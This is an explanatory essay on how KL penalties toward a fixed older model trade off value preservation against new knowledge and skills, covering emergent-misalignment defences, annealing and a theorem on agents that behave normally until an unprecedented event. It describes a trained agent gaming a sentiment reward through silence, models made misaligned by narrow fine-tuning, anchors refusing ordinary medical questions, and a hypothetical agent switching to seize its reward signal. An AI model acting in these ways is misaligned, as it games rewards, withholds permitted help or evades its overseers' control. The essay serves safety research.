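# The tension between a fixed older anchor model and new capabilities or knowledge

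## How a penalty toward an older model resists new facts and skills

Developers who train a new AI model can penalize it for behaving differently from an older model that they already trust. The older model, called the anchor here and the "reference model" in most papers, stays fixed throughout training. The developers hope that the new model will learn whatever the training rewards and otherwise keep the anchor's values, including when it refuses, how honest it is, and how it treats the person it is talking to. But the penalty applies to any difference in behavior. If the new model can describe an election held after the anchor's training data ended, or prove a theorem the anchor cannot, the penalty applies to that difference at the same rate as to a change of values.

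The penalty comes from the training of chatbots. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the usual method. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then train the language model to score highly under it, minus a penalty for moving away from its own starting point. Without the penalty, the best-scoring model would always print the single highest-reward text. The penalty also has a safety purpose, because a reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, present it as a way of keeping very bad outcomes unlikely if they were unlikely under the trusted model. They also note that the method gives up the behaviour that would score best.

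In that recipe, the anchor is the same network one training stage earlier, so it contains nearly all of its successor's knowledge. If the anchor is a separate, older model, its knowledge can be months or years behind the new model's.

### The objective and its optimum

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers call the model a policy when they look at it this way. Training with the penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

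J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, E is the average over responses drawn from the new model π, and π_ref is the anchor. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those same responses. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. The penalty strength β (beta) is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

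The best policy has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches it in three lines. Fix a prompt. The probabilities must sum to 1, so attach a multiplier λ to that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β · (ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

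where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. So the optimum is the anchor's own distribution with each response scaled up according to its reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gets there by another route, rewriting the objective as J(π) = β · (ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)). Every policy then falls short of the best score in exact proportion to its distance from π*, which makes penalized training a matter of imitating one particular target distribution.

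Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the anchor as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of states, so the interpretation applies to an agent working on a long task as well as a chatbot giving one answer. A larger β strengthens the penalty and gives the evidence less weight. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update under a strong penalty as modest.

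The Bayesian reading also shows a problem with using an old model as the prior. A person who gives a claim a prior probability of one in a thousand normally has grounds for doubting it. An old model can give a true sentence the same probability because the event it describes happened after the model's training data ended. The formula uses only the probability, so it treats both cases the same way.

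### A corrected fact and a long solution

Take a question whose answer has changed: who heads a certain government. The anchor gives the old name probability 0.999 and the new name 0.001. The new name earns one more unit of reward. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for the other removes Z and leaves

ln(π*(new)/π*(old)) = −ln 999 + 1/β

Since ln 999 is about 6.9, the two names are equally likely when 1/β equals 6.9, at a beta of about 0.145. In general, the beta that makes the two answers equally likely is the reward difference divided by the natural log of the anchor's odds against the new answer. At a beta of 0.2, the reward multiplies the new name's odds by about 148, too little to overcome the anchor's odds of 999 to 1 against it, and the new name ends at about 13%. Halving beta to 0.1 raises the multiplier to about 22,000, and the new name gets about 96%.

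For rewards of 0 or 1, Dymetman inverts the relation to find the beta that gives the successor a chosen success rate, given the anchor's success rate. A 90% success rate requires a beta of about 0.45 if the anchor already succeeds half the time and about 0.23 if it succeeds one time in ten. For the new name, which the anchor gets right one time in a thousand, the same formula gives 0.11. An old model will be slightly out of date on some questions and badly out of date on others, but the same beta applies to all of them. A developer who chose 0.23 to suit the one-in-ten questions would leave the success rate on the new name at about 7%.

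Suppose the successor has learned a skill and can write a correct 40-token solution to a problem (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the anchor gives each token a probability of 0.1, given the tokens before it. That is not very low for a single token, but the probabilities multiply, so the anchor gives the whole solution a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The penalty for adopting it is about 92 nats, compared with 6.9 for the new name. The reward for a correct answer is still one unit, so the solution breaks even with a wrong answer that the anchor gives a probability near 1 only when beta is about 0.011.

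| Beta | New name (anchor probability 0.001) | New 40-token solution (anchor probability 10⁻⁴⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.2 | 13% | about 10⁻³⁸ |
| 0.1 | 96% | about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | about 7 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty strength of 0.04 for its baseline, although the method there rescales rewards within each batch of answers, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. In the row for 0.04, the model learns the single changed fact as if there were no penalty but still cannot reach the solution.

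Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a similar limit for a whole training run in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, and training starts at the anchor and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence averaged over prompts can never exceed (1 − starting reward)/β. With a beta of 0.1, that is at most 10 nats. However long it lasts, such a run cannot master a training set made up mostly of problems that need 92-nat solutions.

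The example can overstate the penalty in two ways. First, there are usually many ways to write a correct solution, and the penalty depends on the anchor's total probability for all of them. A million equally likely wordings would reduce it from 92 nats to about 78. Second, and more importantly, the anchor may be able to predict the rest of a solution given a surprising first step, in which case almost all of the penalty falls on that step. The penalty is therefore mild for skills where the anchor is unlikely to produce the first step but can predict the later ones, and severe for work where it can't predict the later steps either.

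Cohen and colleagues showed the same mechanism with an unwanted behavior. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral playing the student, and rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was also the anchor. Instead of setting a beta, they gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget. Mixtral then predicted more silence from the pattern in the transcript, so staying silent used very little of what remained. With 10 nats, the agent did this with moderate success. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the unmodified model better than the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons.

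The experiment was small, with three usable runs at each budget, and the 92-nat figure for the solution is only a calculation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that a KL limit will not sort good changes from bad ones. A crude, repetitive habit adds little KL divergence because it is easy to predict once begun, whereas original work adds much more because it stays hard to predict. Cohen and colleagues conclude that practitioners should consider total KL divergence rather than divergence per token, because a low average over a long conversation can hide a complete change of behaviour.

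### The same arithmetic for values

The numbers in the table's middle column also apply if the user asks for help stalking someone instead of asking about the government. Suppose the anchor refuses with probability 0.999 and complies with probability 0.001, and a flawed reward model scores compliance one unit higher. The successor then complies 13% of the time at a beta of 0.2 and 96% of the time at 0.1. Any beta low enough for the successor to learn the new name also lets it learn to comply with the stalking request, because the formula includes the anchor's probability and the reward but not the meaning of the response.

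Moya and colleagues turn this observation into an impossibility result for training in which an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers along with the right ones. They show that no correction based only on the training record can be guaranteed to suppress the accepted errors without also suppressing correct answers. They imagine two worlds in which the checker accepts exactly the same responses, but the correct ones in the first world are the errors in the second. The training record is identical in both, so the correction must be identical too, and whatever suppresses errors in one world suppresses correct answers in the other. The same proof covers a KL penalty, because it depends only on the policy and the anchor, and it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

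Here, the "correct answer" is the new name and the "accepted error" is help with stalking. The anchor makes both responses improbable and the reward favours both, so telling them apart requires something other than the anchor and the reward. Moya and colleagues use audits, in which a person or a better checker labels a sample of the accepted answers. The result shows that a plain penalty cannot be guaranteed to work in every case, though it may still work on a particular task.

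They also show that the probability of any behaviour, averaged over prompts, can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This guarantees little change when the divergence is tiny, but at 2 nats the limit reaches 1 and rules out nothing. Fully adopting the new name requires a divergence of 6.9 nats on the prompt that calls for it.

### Where the reward makes no difference

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, and the formula gives the same odds between them as the anchor does, at any beta above zero. This is very good for preserving values, because a disposition that the reward neither favours nor disfavours survives in the ideal optimum even under a weak penalty.

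The penalty can remove new facts that a successor has already learned. Suppose the successor begins as a freshly pretrained model that gives the new name probability 0.99, and the reward in this stage scores only politeness, so either name can earn the same reward. The optimum does not depend on where the successor started, so ideal training returns the new name to the older model's 0.001, and a smaller beta does not help. Moya and colleagues analyze a similar case in which the penalty is on the gap in log-odds instead of the KL divergence. Their policy begins by favouring the correct answer more strongly than the reference model does, but the checker accepts both answers, and the penalty steadily removes that advantage. A developer can reward a successor for some new facts, but not for every fact that has changed since the older model's cutoff.

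The good news about values is also less certain than the formula suggests, because real networks cannot always represent the ideal optimum. Dymetman built a toy case with three possible tokens and sequences three tokens long. The checker accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match, but the model he trained could look back only one token. At a beta of 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on three of the nine, whereas the anchor, restricted to accepted sequences, would have given the other six about half of the total. At 0.1, the trained model put 97% on just one. The reward did not require this narrowing, which happened because the model could not both score well and keep its probability spread across the accepted sequences.

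We can't assume those percentages hold for a large language model, but the mechanism is relevant to its dispositions. The parameters that encode a refusal also affect other behavior, and a low beta does less to stop training for another purpose from disturbing them.

### What makes an anchor old

An anchor can be outdated because it is less capable, because its training data ended earlier, or because its developers' standards have changed since they trained it. The penalty does not distinguish between these cases, although each needs to be handled differently.

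A weaker anchor gives low probability to long stretches of good work, which produces the 92-nat penalties. It can also make an already better successor worse, as experiments with weaker teachers and stronger students have found. An earlier knowledge cutoff mostly affects short spans such as names, dates and prices. Each is easy to correct if the reward covers it, but there are many of them, and the penalty undoes corrections that the reward does not cover.

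Older norms pose a different problem. The anchor may refuse ordinary medical questions that its developers now want answered. Developers use an anchor to resist change, but here it preserves behavior they no longer want. Adjusting beta doesn't determine which of the anchor's norms are worth keeping, so the developers have to decide that and find a way to build the decision into training. Any real anchor a generation old will have outdated facts, skills and norms, and all three often affect a single answer. For example, a current medical question can require knowledge of a newer drug, better reasoning about dosage and a less cautious tone.

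### Zero probability, direction and vocabulary

If the anchor gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward, because any policy that gave it a positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the anchor. Cohen and colleagues count this as a virtue of the KL penalty, since bad outcomes that are impossible under the anchor stay impossible, but the same is true of good outcomes. In practice, standard language models give every token some positive probability, however small, so the penalty for producing a response that is very improbable under the anchor is normally large but finite. Exact zeros appear when developers block certain tokens or cut off the improbable ones.

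The order of the two models in the KL divergence also affects what the penalty discourages. The penalty described so far, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. It averages over the new model's responses and penalizes the new model for giving responses that the anchor would rarely give. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the anchor's responses and penalizes the new model for no longer giving them. Ordinary imitation, in which a model trains on a set of the anchor's answers, minimizes the forward version.

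For the 40-token solution, the reverse penalty is far larger than the forward one. Moving half of the successor's probability onto the solution adds about 45 nats to the reverse penalty and 0.7 to the forward penalty. With a forward penalty in the objective, the optimum gives the solution a probability of roughly 1 − β, or 90% at a beta of 0.1, where the reverse penalty shut it out. But the forward penalty allows more novelty of every kind, including harmful novelty. At a beta of 0.2, compliance with the stalking request rises from 13% under the reverse penalty to about 80% under the forward one. The forward penalty also makes it hard to remove outdated facts, because it becomes infinite if the successor drops anything that the anchor sometimes says. At the same beta of 0.2, the outdated name keeps a share of about 20%.

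Both versions compare two probabilities for the same sequence, so Korbak and colleagues define their models over sequences of tokens from one vocabulary. But developers often change the vocabulary between model generations. A word that is one token for the successor may be three for the anchor, which leaves no matching probability for the ratio at that position. An older model with a different vocabulary therefore cannot serve as an anchor for the usual token-by-token comparison without some method of translation.

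### Laboratories that drop the penalty

One response is to remove the penalty, as several laboratories have done for tasks where a rule can check the answer, such as mathematics or code that must pass tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, calls this common practice. It says that removal makes updates less restricted and that training neither became unstable nor over-optimized the reward. *MiMo* (2025), from Xiaomi, reports that removal frees the model's full potential without harming stability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) instead dropped the penalty because the new model and the anchor together did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

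Results from removing the penalty are mixed. *Target Policy Optimization* found that without it, its baseline collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end, with errors rising during training. But the reference model in that experiment was a snapshot of the policy that had just generated the training data. The result therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves in one step, but it doesn't support keeping the policy close to a model from last year.

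Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, agree that the KL penalty slows training and limits how much a policy can learn. They warn that dropping it invites reward hacking, meaning high scores for unwanted behaviour, when the reward comes from a learned reward model or from another language model acting as judge. Their substitute steers training toward regions where small changes to the model barely alter the reward, and it beat the KL penalty in their experiments. However, it is designed to keep the reward accurate and has no anchor whose values it could preserve. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that in practice an explicit penalty often achieves little more than stopping training early, once the policy has moved a set distance.

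The case for dropping the penalty is fairly strong for a developer who cares about mathematics scores, but it does not carry over to values. The reasons in *Olmo 3* and *MiMo* concern how freely the policy can learn and whether training stays stable, and a model can do well on both while its refusals change. Dymetman's analysis shows why a rule-checked reward would not prevent this. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes the check scores the same, so the reward does not favor a policy that keeps the anchor's manner and values over one that has lost them. Many of the dispositions that developers want to keep also have no rule-based check, so developers have to rely on reward models and judges, which is where Ackermann and colleagues locate the danger.

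### The test for escaping the trade-off

A method escapes the trade-off if the successor keeps the anchor's dispositions as well as it would under a full penalty and learns new facts and skills as well as it would with no penalty. In the worked example, a beta of 1 holds both compliance with the stalking request and the new name to 0.3%. Without a penalty, both go to 100%. A method that escaped the trade-off would put the new name and the 40-token solution near 100% and leave compliance near 0.3%.

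Checking this requires two training runs from the same starting model on the same data, one with the full penalty and one without, and measurements of both new learning and dispositions. New learning is easy to measure, using benchmarks for skills and questions about recent events for facts. Dispositions need separate tests, such as requests the anchor would refuse or situations that tempt a model to deceive, and some of these should lie outside the training prompts. The KL divergence cannot replace these tests, since Cohen and colleagues' teacher went silent within a KL budget of 20 nats, less than a quarter of what one honest 40-token solution can add.

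## Fine-tuning with a penalty toward the original model: protection and cost

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. AI companies sell it as a service. A customer uploads examples and gets back an adapted model, and the company hopes that the model's behavior elsewhere has not changed. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defenses that a company could switch on by default, including a KL penalty with the original model as the anchor. They measured how much bad behavior each defense prevented and how much harmless learning it blocked.

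The anchor here is the same model just before fine-tuning, so if the penalty blocks learning, the reason cannot be that the anchor has an old knowledge cutoff or is a weaker network.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when asked for help with Python. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies in answer to factual questions and dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, and a customer can cause it without meaning to.

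Kaczér and colleagues induced misalignment with four datasets of subtly harmful answers, one of code with security holes and three of bad advice on law, medicine and security. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion), on 5,400 examples from each dataset, then asked them 24 open-ended general questions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

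Before fine-tuning, the 7B model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 4% with the code dataset and to between 20% and 26% with the other three. The 32B model reached 41% on two of them. Even *secure* code examples raised the 7B model's rate to 1.3%, which suggests that some of the damage occurs because any fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training.

### The defences

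For the KL penalty, the researchers added a second term to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_CE + λ · KL(new model, original model)

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer, and λ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as beta did in the reward formula. The KL term is computed only on the customer's examples, so it can protect answers to other questions only indirectly, through the weights that produce both. The method needs little extra memory because this type of fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and freezes the rest. Switching the adapter off recovers the anchor, so there is no need to keep a second copy in memory.

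The second defence, LDIFS, penalizes the distance between the two models' internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. SafeLoRA adjusts the weights after training. It treats the difference between the instruction-trained model and the base model it was trained from as a direction of alignment, and projects any weight update that points too far from that direction onto it. Interleaving mixes ordinary harmless requests and good answers into the customer's data, adding 5% more data in the main experiments.

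Preventive steering, the least intuitive of the five methods, adds a fixed vector associated with "evil" conduct to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward. The idea is that because the vector already pushes the model toward that conduct, training will change the weights less in that direction.

### What the penalty prevented

The KL penalty cut emergent misalignment by about 91% on average in the 7B model and 93% in the 32B model. Interleaving did nearly as well, at 87% and 90%. Steering worked best in the 7B model, with a reduction of about 97%, while SafeLoRA's was about 45% and LDIFS had almost no effect. The penalty also kept answers coherent. On the code dataset, it cut incoherent answers to general questions from 19% to under 1%, whereas interleaving raised them from 19% to 26% on the security dataset.

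Kaczér and colleagues measured how much of the customer's lesson survived by counting harmful answers to new questions from the training domain. A higher count is better here because the narrow lesson stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach. The penalty roughly halved the count, while interleaving preserved it. The balance between protection and learning depended on the penalty strength, as these figures for the 7B model show. The first number in each cell is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the percentage of harmful answers within the training domain.

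| Penalty strength λ | Code | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 25.3 / 22.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 23.5 / 22.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 18.4 / 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 3.0 / 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

On the code dataset, a penalty strength of 0.03 nearly avoids the trade-off, removing 87% of the broad misalignment while keeping 97% of the narrow lesson. This is probably because the training data contain insecure code but no praise of Nazis, so the loss does little to reinforce the broad misbehavior and a weak penalty is enough to remove it. No penalty strength works as well on the legal dataset, where the one that removes most of the broad misalignment also removes 60% of the lesson. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences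 mean little.

### Which harmless tasks suffered

A company wouldn't want its model to learn bad legal advice, so halving that learning is a drawback only if the penalty also impairs harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with OpSwap, an artificial task made up of arithmetic problems in four tiers. Tier 0 is ordinary arithmetic. Tier 1 swaps the signs for addition and multiplication, so that 4 + 2 equals 8. Tier 2 also swaps subtraction and division, and tier 3 gives all four signs new meanings. A more realistic task, FoQA, consists of questions in Faroese, a language with 70,000 speakers. Each answer is a phrase from an accompanying passage.

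| Defence | OpSwap tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 40.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, no defence | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 48.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 29.4% | 34.9% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 40.1% | 28.6% | 34.8% | 32.0% | 43.8% |
| Interleaving, 5% | 36.2% | 29.4% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 43.9% |

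With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing in tiers 1 to 3, where its scores were the same as before training. No other defence in the table did comparable harm, and the penalty did no harm on ordinary arithmetic or Faroese.

The OpSwap result fits the idea that the tasks that suffered were those requiring the largest departure from the original model, though its scores do not get worse from tier to tier because they are already at the floor at tier 1. The Faroese result is harder to fit. The researchers chose Faroese as a task far from what the model knew, and the untrained model scored zero on it, as it did on the swapped operators. The two zeros probably have different causes. A model that gives nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2 gives almost none to 8. A model that reads Faroese badly, or that answers in a full sentence where the test requires an exact phrase,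 may still give a fair probability to words copied from the passage. The penalty depends on that probability and not on the test score. On this reading, the penalty most hinders learning things that contradict the original model, such as a change of government.

The complete failure on OpSwap is still surprising. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it counteracts a penalty more strongly than a reward of one unit does. Suppose the anchor gives the right token a one-in-a-million chance, the penalty is the reverse KL divergence at a strength of 0.1, and both terms carry equal weight per token. The total loss is then lowest when the new model gives that token a probability of about 0.69. A model at that optimum would get a good share of answers right, so either training stopped well short of it or the software weighted the two terms differently. With a longer run or a penalty strength of 0.03,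 the model might have learned part of the task.

The penalty's effect was more gradual in a reinforcement-learning test, where Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on grade-school mathematics. Without a penalty, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With a beta of 0.1 it reached 88%, with 0.3 it reached 78%, and with 1.0 it ended at 61%, slightly worse than before training. Interleaving reduced accuracy little or not at all. Preventive steering, the strongest defence against misalignment in the 7B model, lowered accuracy to 38% at the strength tested. Yet the same steering improved the Faroese score by eight points, and the researchers do not know why. Steering is a poor default because it helped on one task and hurt on the other.

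### How well the protection holds

The penalty works only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a KL term to train a model that misbehaved only in its training domain. That model fitted its training data less well than a broadly misaligned one, and after a little further training without the penalty, the misbehavior spread beyond that domain. A company that removes the penalty for a later stage of training could lose what the earlier stage preserved.

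The standard tests can also miss remaining misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* examined models whose developers had tried to repair or prevent misalignment, for example by later fine-tuning on good data, or by adding an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior look permissible. These models answered simple questions acceptably, but the broad misbehavior came back when the same questions included cues from the training context. A model protected by a KL penalty could have the same hidden fault, and a low misalignment score on general questions would not rule it out.

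*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* used the same two Qwen models to investigate why studies disagree about mixing in good data. Much of the disagreement came from the standard test, because longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment. The ranking of defences is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages, though the results for the penalty and interleaving are too close to tell which works better.

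### Situations the anchor never met

Reinforcement learning is a harsher test of an anchor than fine-tuning, which copies a fixed set of examples, because the agent searches for whatever scores well, possibly in situations nobody foresaw. Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can give very little protection there if the anchor predicts what a trusted agent would do instead of being the trusted agent itself. Language models begin as such predictors, since their initial training teaches them to predict what people write.

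Divergences between models do not add up like ordinary distances. Suppose the trusted people would never send a certain email, but the predictor is uncertain and assigns it a probability of 0.5%. A new model that also sends it 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the people.

The theorem makes this worse. It assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the trusted agent chooses its actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and the predictor updates the weights as it observes the agent. (This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out exactly.) A second agent then maximizes a utility function U, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the predictor over its whole life. Now let E be an event that has never happened before. For any score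 v below the best achievable, there is a policy that scores above v once E has happened, and its divergence from the predictor from then on is at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ(h) is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The third term supplies a number that the program needs in order to know when its search has succeeded. The proof goes like this:

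1. Take any program that might describe the trusted agent, and write a second one that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues U.
2. The second program is longer only by the bits needed to describe E, U and the target score, plus the constant. Call the total Δ. It therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ of the first program's weight.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of evidence can change the ratio between them.
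4. When E does happen, the predictor must give the switch to pursuing U a probability of at least 2^−Δ.
5. An agent that makes the switch pays at most Δ bits, once, however long it carries on afterwards.

If Δ were 500 bits, a figure chosen only for scale, the penalty would be about 350 nats, less than the total for four of the 40-token solutions in the earlier example. As with the teacher's silence, a lasting change of behavior can incur a smaller penalty than a few pieces of useful work.

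This is dangerous only if high scores are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that the utility function is flawed, that near-perfect scores come only from unacceptable behavior such as seizing control of the reward signal, and that the agent is clever enough to work this out. Under these assumptions, any KL limit loose enough to allow the switch also allows a policy nobody wants.

More data about the trusted agent barely helps, because it only uses up simple events that have not happened yet. A second result shows that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a certain round number of time steps is a simple event of this kind. The agent can imitate the predictor perfectly until then, use none of its KL budget, and switch. Another measure of distance would not be an easy fix either. With a limit on total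 variation distance, only the actions that maximize the flawed utility become more likely, even if the anchor copies the trusted agent perfectly.

This argument seems to apply especially strongly to an older anchor, though the theorem does not discuss one. For a model whose training data ended two years ago, a conversation about last month's news is already unprecedented, and the situation has a short description, "the prompt mentions a date after the cutoff."

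### The evidence from a real language model

The silent teacher described earlier came from a test of this mechanism. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but found no setting that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-scoring strategy, the penalty no longer held it back, and a penalty strong enough to do so kept it from learning anything. They therefore set a fixed budget. The 20-nat agent also used part of its budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward.

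They then doubled the length of the conversation and kept the budget the same. The 10-nat agents stayed silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents did so more often. If the average divergence per token were what mattered, the behavior should have become more normal.

The experiment also suggests that the anchor overestimated how often the people in its training data stay silent. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who has just apologized for being a bother. This is a plausible guess about the training data, but they did not measure it. If it is right, the agent's behavior differed more from that of real people than from the anchor's.

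The theorem does not describe present systems. A neural network is not a Solomonoff predictor, and the theorem does not establish how much probability a real network gives to "behave normally until E, then stop". The teacher's conversations contained no unprecedented event, and its silence was rude but not catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues say that current models and training are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Their experiment confirmed that switching to a simple pattern incurs little penalty. It did not confirm the step that links high scores to short programs, because silence is a simple policy whether or not it scores well.

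This is compatible with the large reductions in emergent misalignment, because the models that showed them were trained to copy examples, and that training did not involve a search for the easiest way around the penalty.

### An anchor that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with a pessimistic one. It keeps only the hypotheses about the trusted agent that remain reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three hypotheses remain, and they put the probability of action A at 0.9, 0.6 and 1, and of action B at 0.1, 0.4 and 0. The pessimistic predictor gives A 0.6 and B zero. These add up to 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is the probability that a human is asked what to do.

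If the hypotheses kept include the true description of the trusted agent, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds the probability that the trusted agent would take it. A new model within a given KL budget of the pessimistic predictor is then within the same budget of the trusted agent, and it cannot do anything the trusted agent would never do. Keeping enough hypotheses makes this hold with any desired probability below one. Requests for help also become rare over time.

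Nobody knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently. Cohen and colleagues consider using several models in its place but are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible. The proposal would also make new learning harder. In the example of the changed government, if even one plausible hypothesis gave the new name zero probability, the model could not use the name and would have to ask a person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behavior in this way could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

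That limit was the main objection when readers discussed the paper by Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong. One commenter wrote that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves, and that a superhuman system needs a more direct definition of good and bad. Another replied that whoever can judge rewards in a new situation can probably also judge what normal behavior there would be, so imitation is not necessarily more limited than rewards. The first commenter answered that rewards apply more widely, because a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps that led to it.

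The first commenter is more convincing on skills, where the anchor lacks the steps, as with the 40-token solution. A third suggestion in the same discussion was to apply the penalty at several scales, to a summary of the text as well as to its tokens. A teacher's long silence might incur only a small penalty token by token and still look very strange in a one-line summary, though the commenter said this would need testing.

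## Weakening the penalty during training

A penalty strong enough to keep values from changing also blocks new learning, so some developers start training with a high beta, which holds the new model close to the anchor, and then lower it on a schedule. Researchers call this annealing. The developers hope the new model will take on the anchor's behavior early and later learn what the anchor could not do.

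The idea comes from work on game-playing agents, where researchers used the older model to save training time, not to preserve values.

### A student that outgrows its teacher

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large network on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. The teacher was a smaller network that had already practiced the same tasks. The student chose its own actions, and its training loss was

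L = L_RL + λ_k · H(teacher, student)

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. H is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's action probabilities in the situations the student reaches. Apart from a term the student cannot affect, H equals the forward KL divergence, so it penalizes the student for giving low probability to actions the teacher would take. The weight λ_k has the same role as beta and can change with the training step k.

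The table gives the agents' average scores after 1 billion and 10 billion frames of the simulation, on a scale where 100 is human level.

| Weight on the teacher | 1 billion frames | 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| The small teacher itself | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large network, no teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
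| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Tuned automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

With a constant weight, the student did well early but stopped improving near its teacher's level, more than ten points below a network trained without a teacher. The best schedules for lowering the weight beat that network by about nine points, but the slowest gained almost nothing. Schmitt and colleagues say they did not know in advance that the weight needed to fall quickly.

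The automatic tuning trained a population of agents in parallel. Agents with low scores copied the network and settings of agents with higher scores, then varied the settings slightly. The weight on the teacher fell to almost zero after 2 billion frames. In another experiment, each task had its own specialist teacher. One teacher had never learned its version of laser tag, and the tuning quickly reduced that teacher's weight to zero.

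Adjusting the penalty's weight to raise the score is sensible if the score is all that matters. But it will also lower the weight wherever the anchor's refusals reduce the reward, and a developer would want to keep the anchor in those cases.

### Fading the penalty on simulated robots

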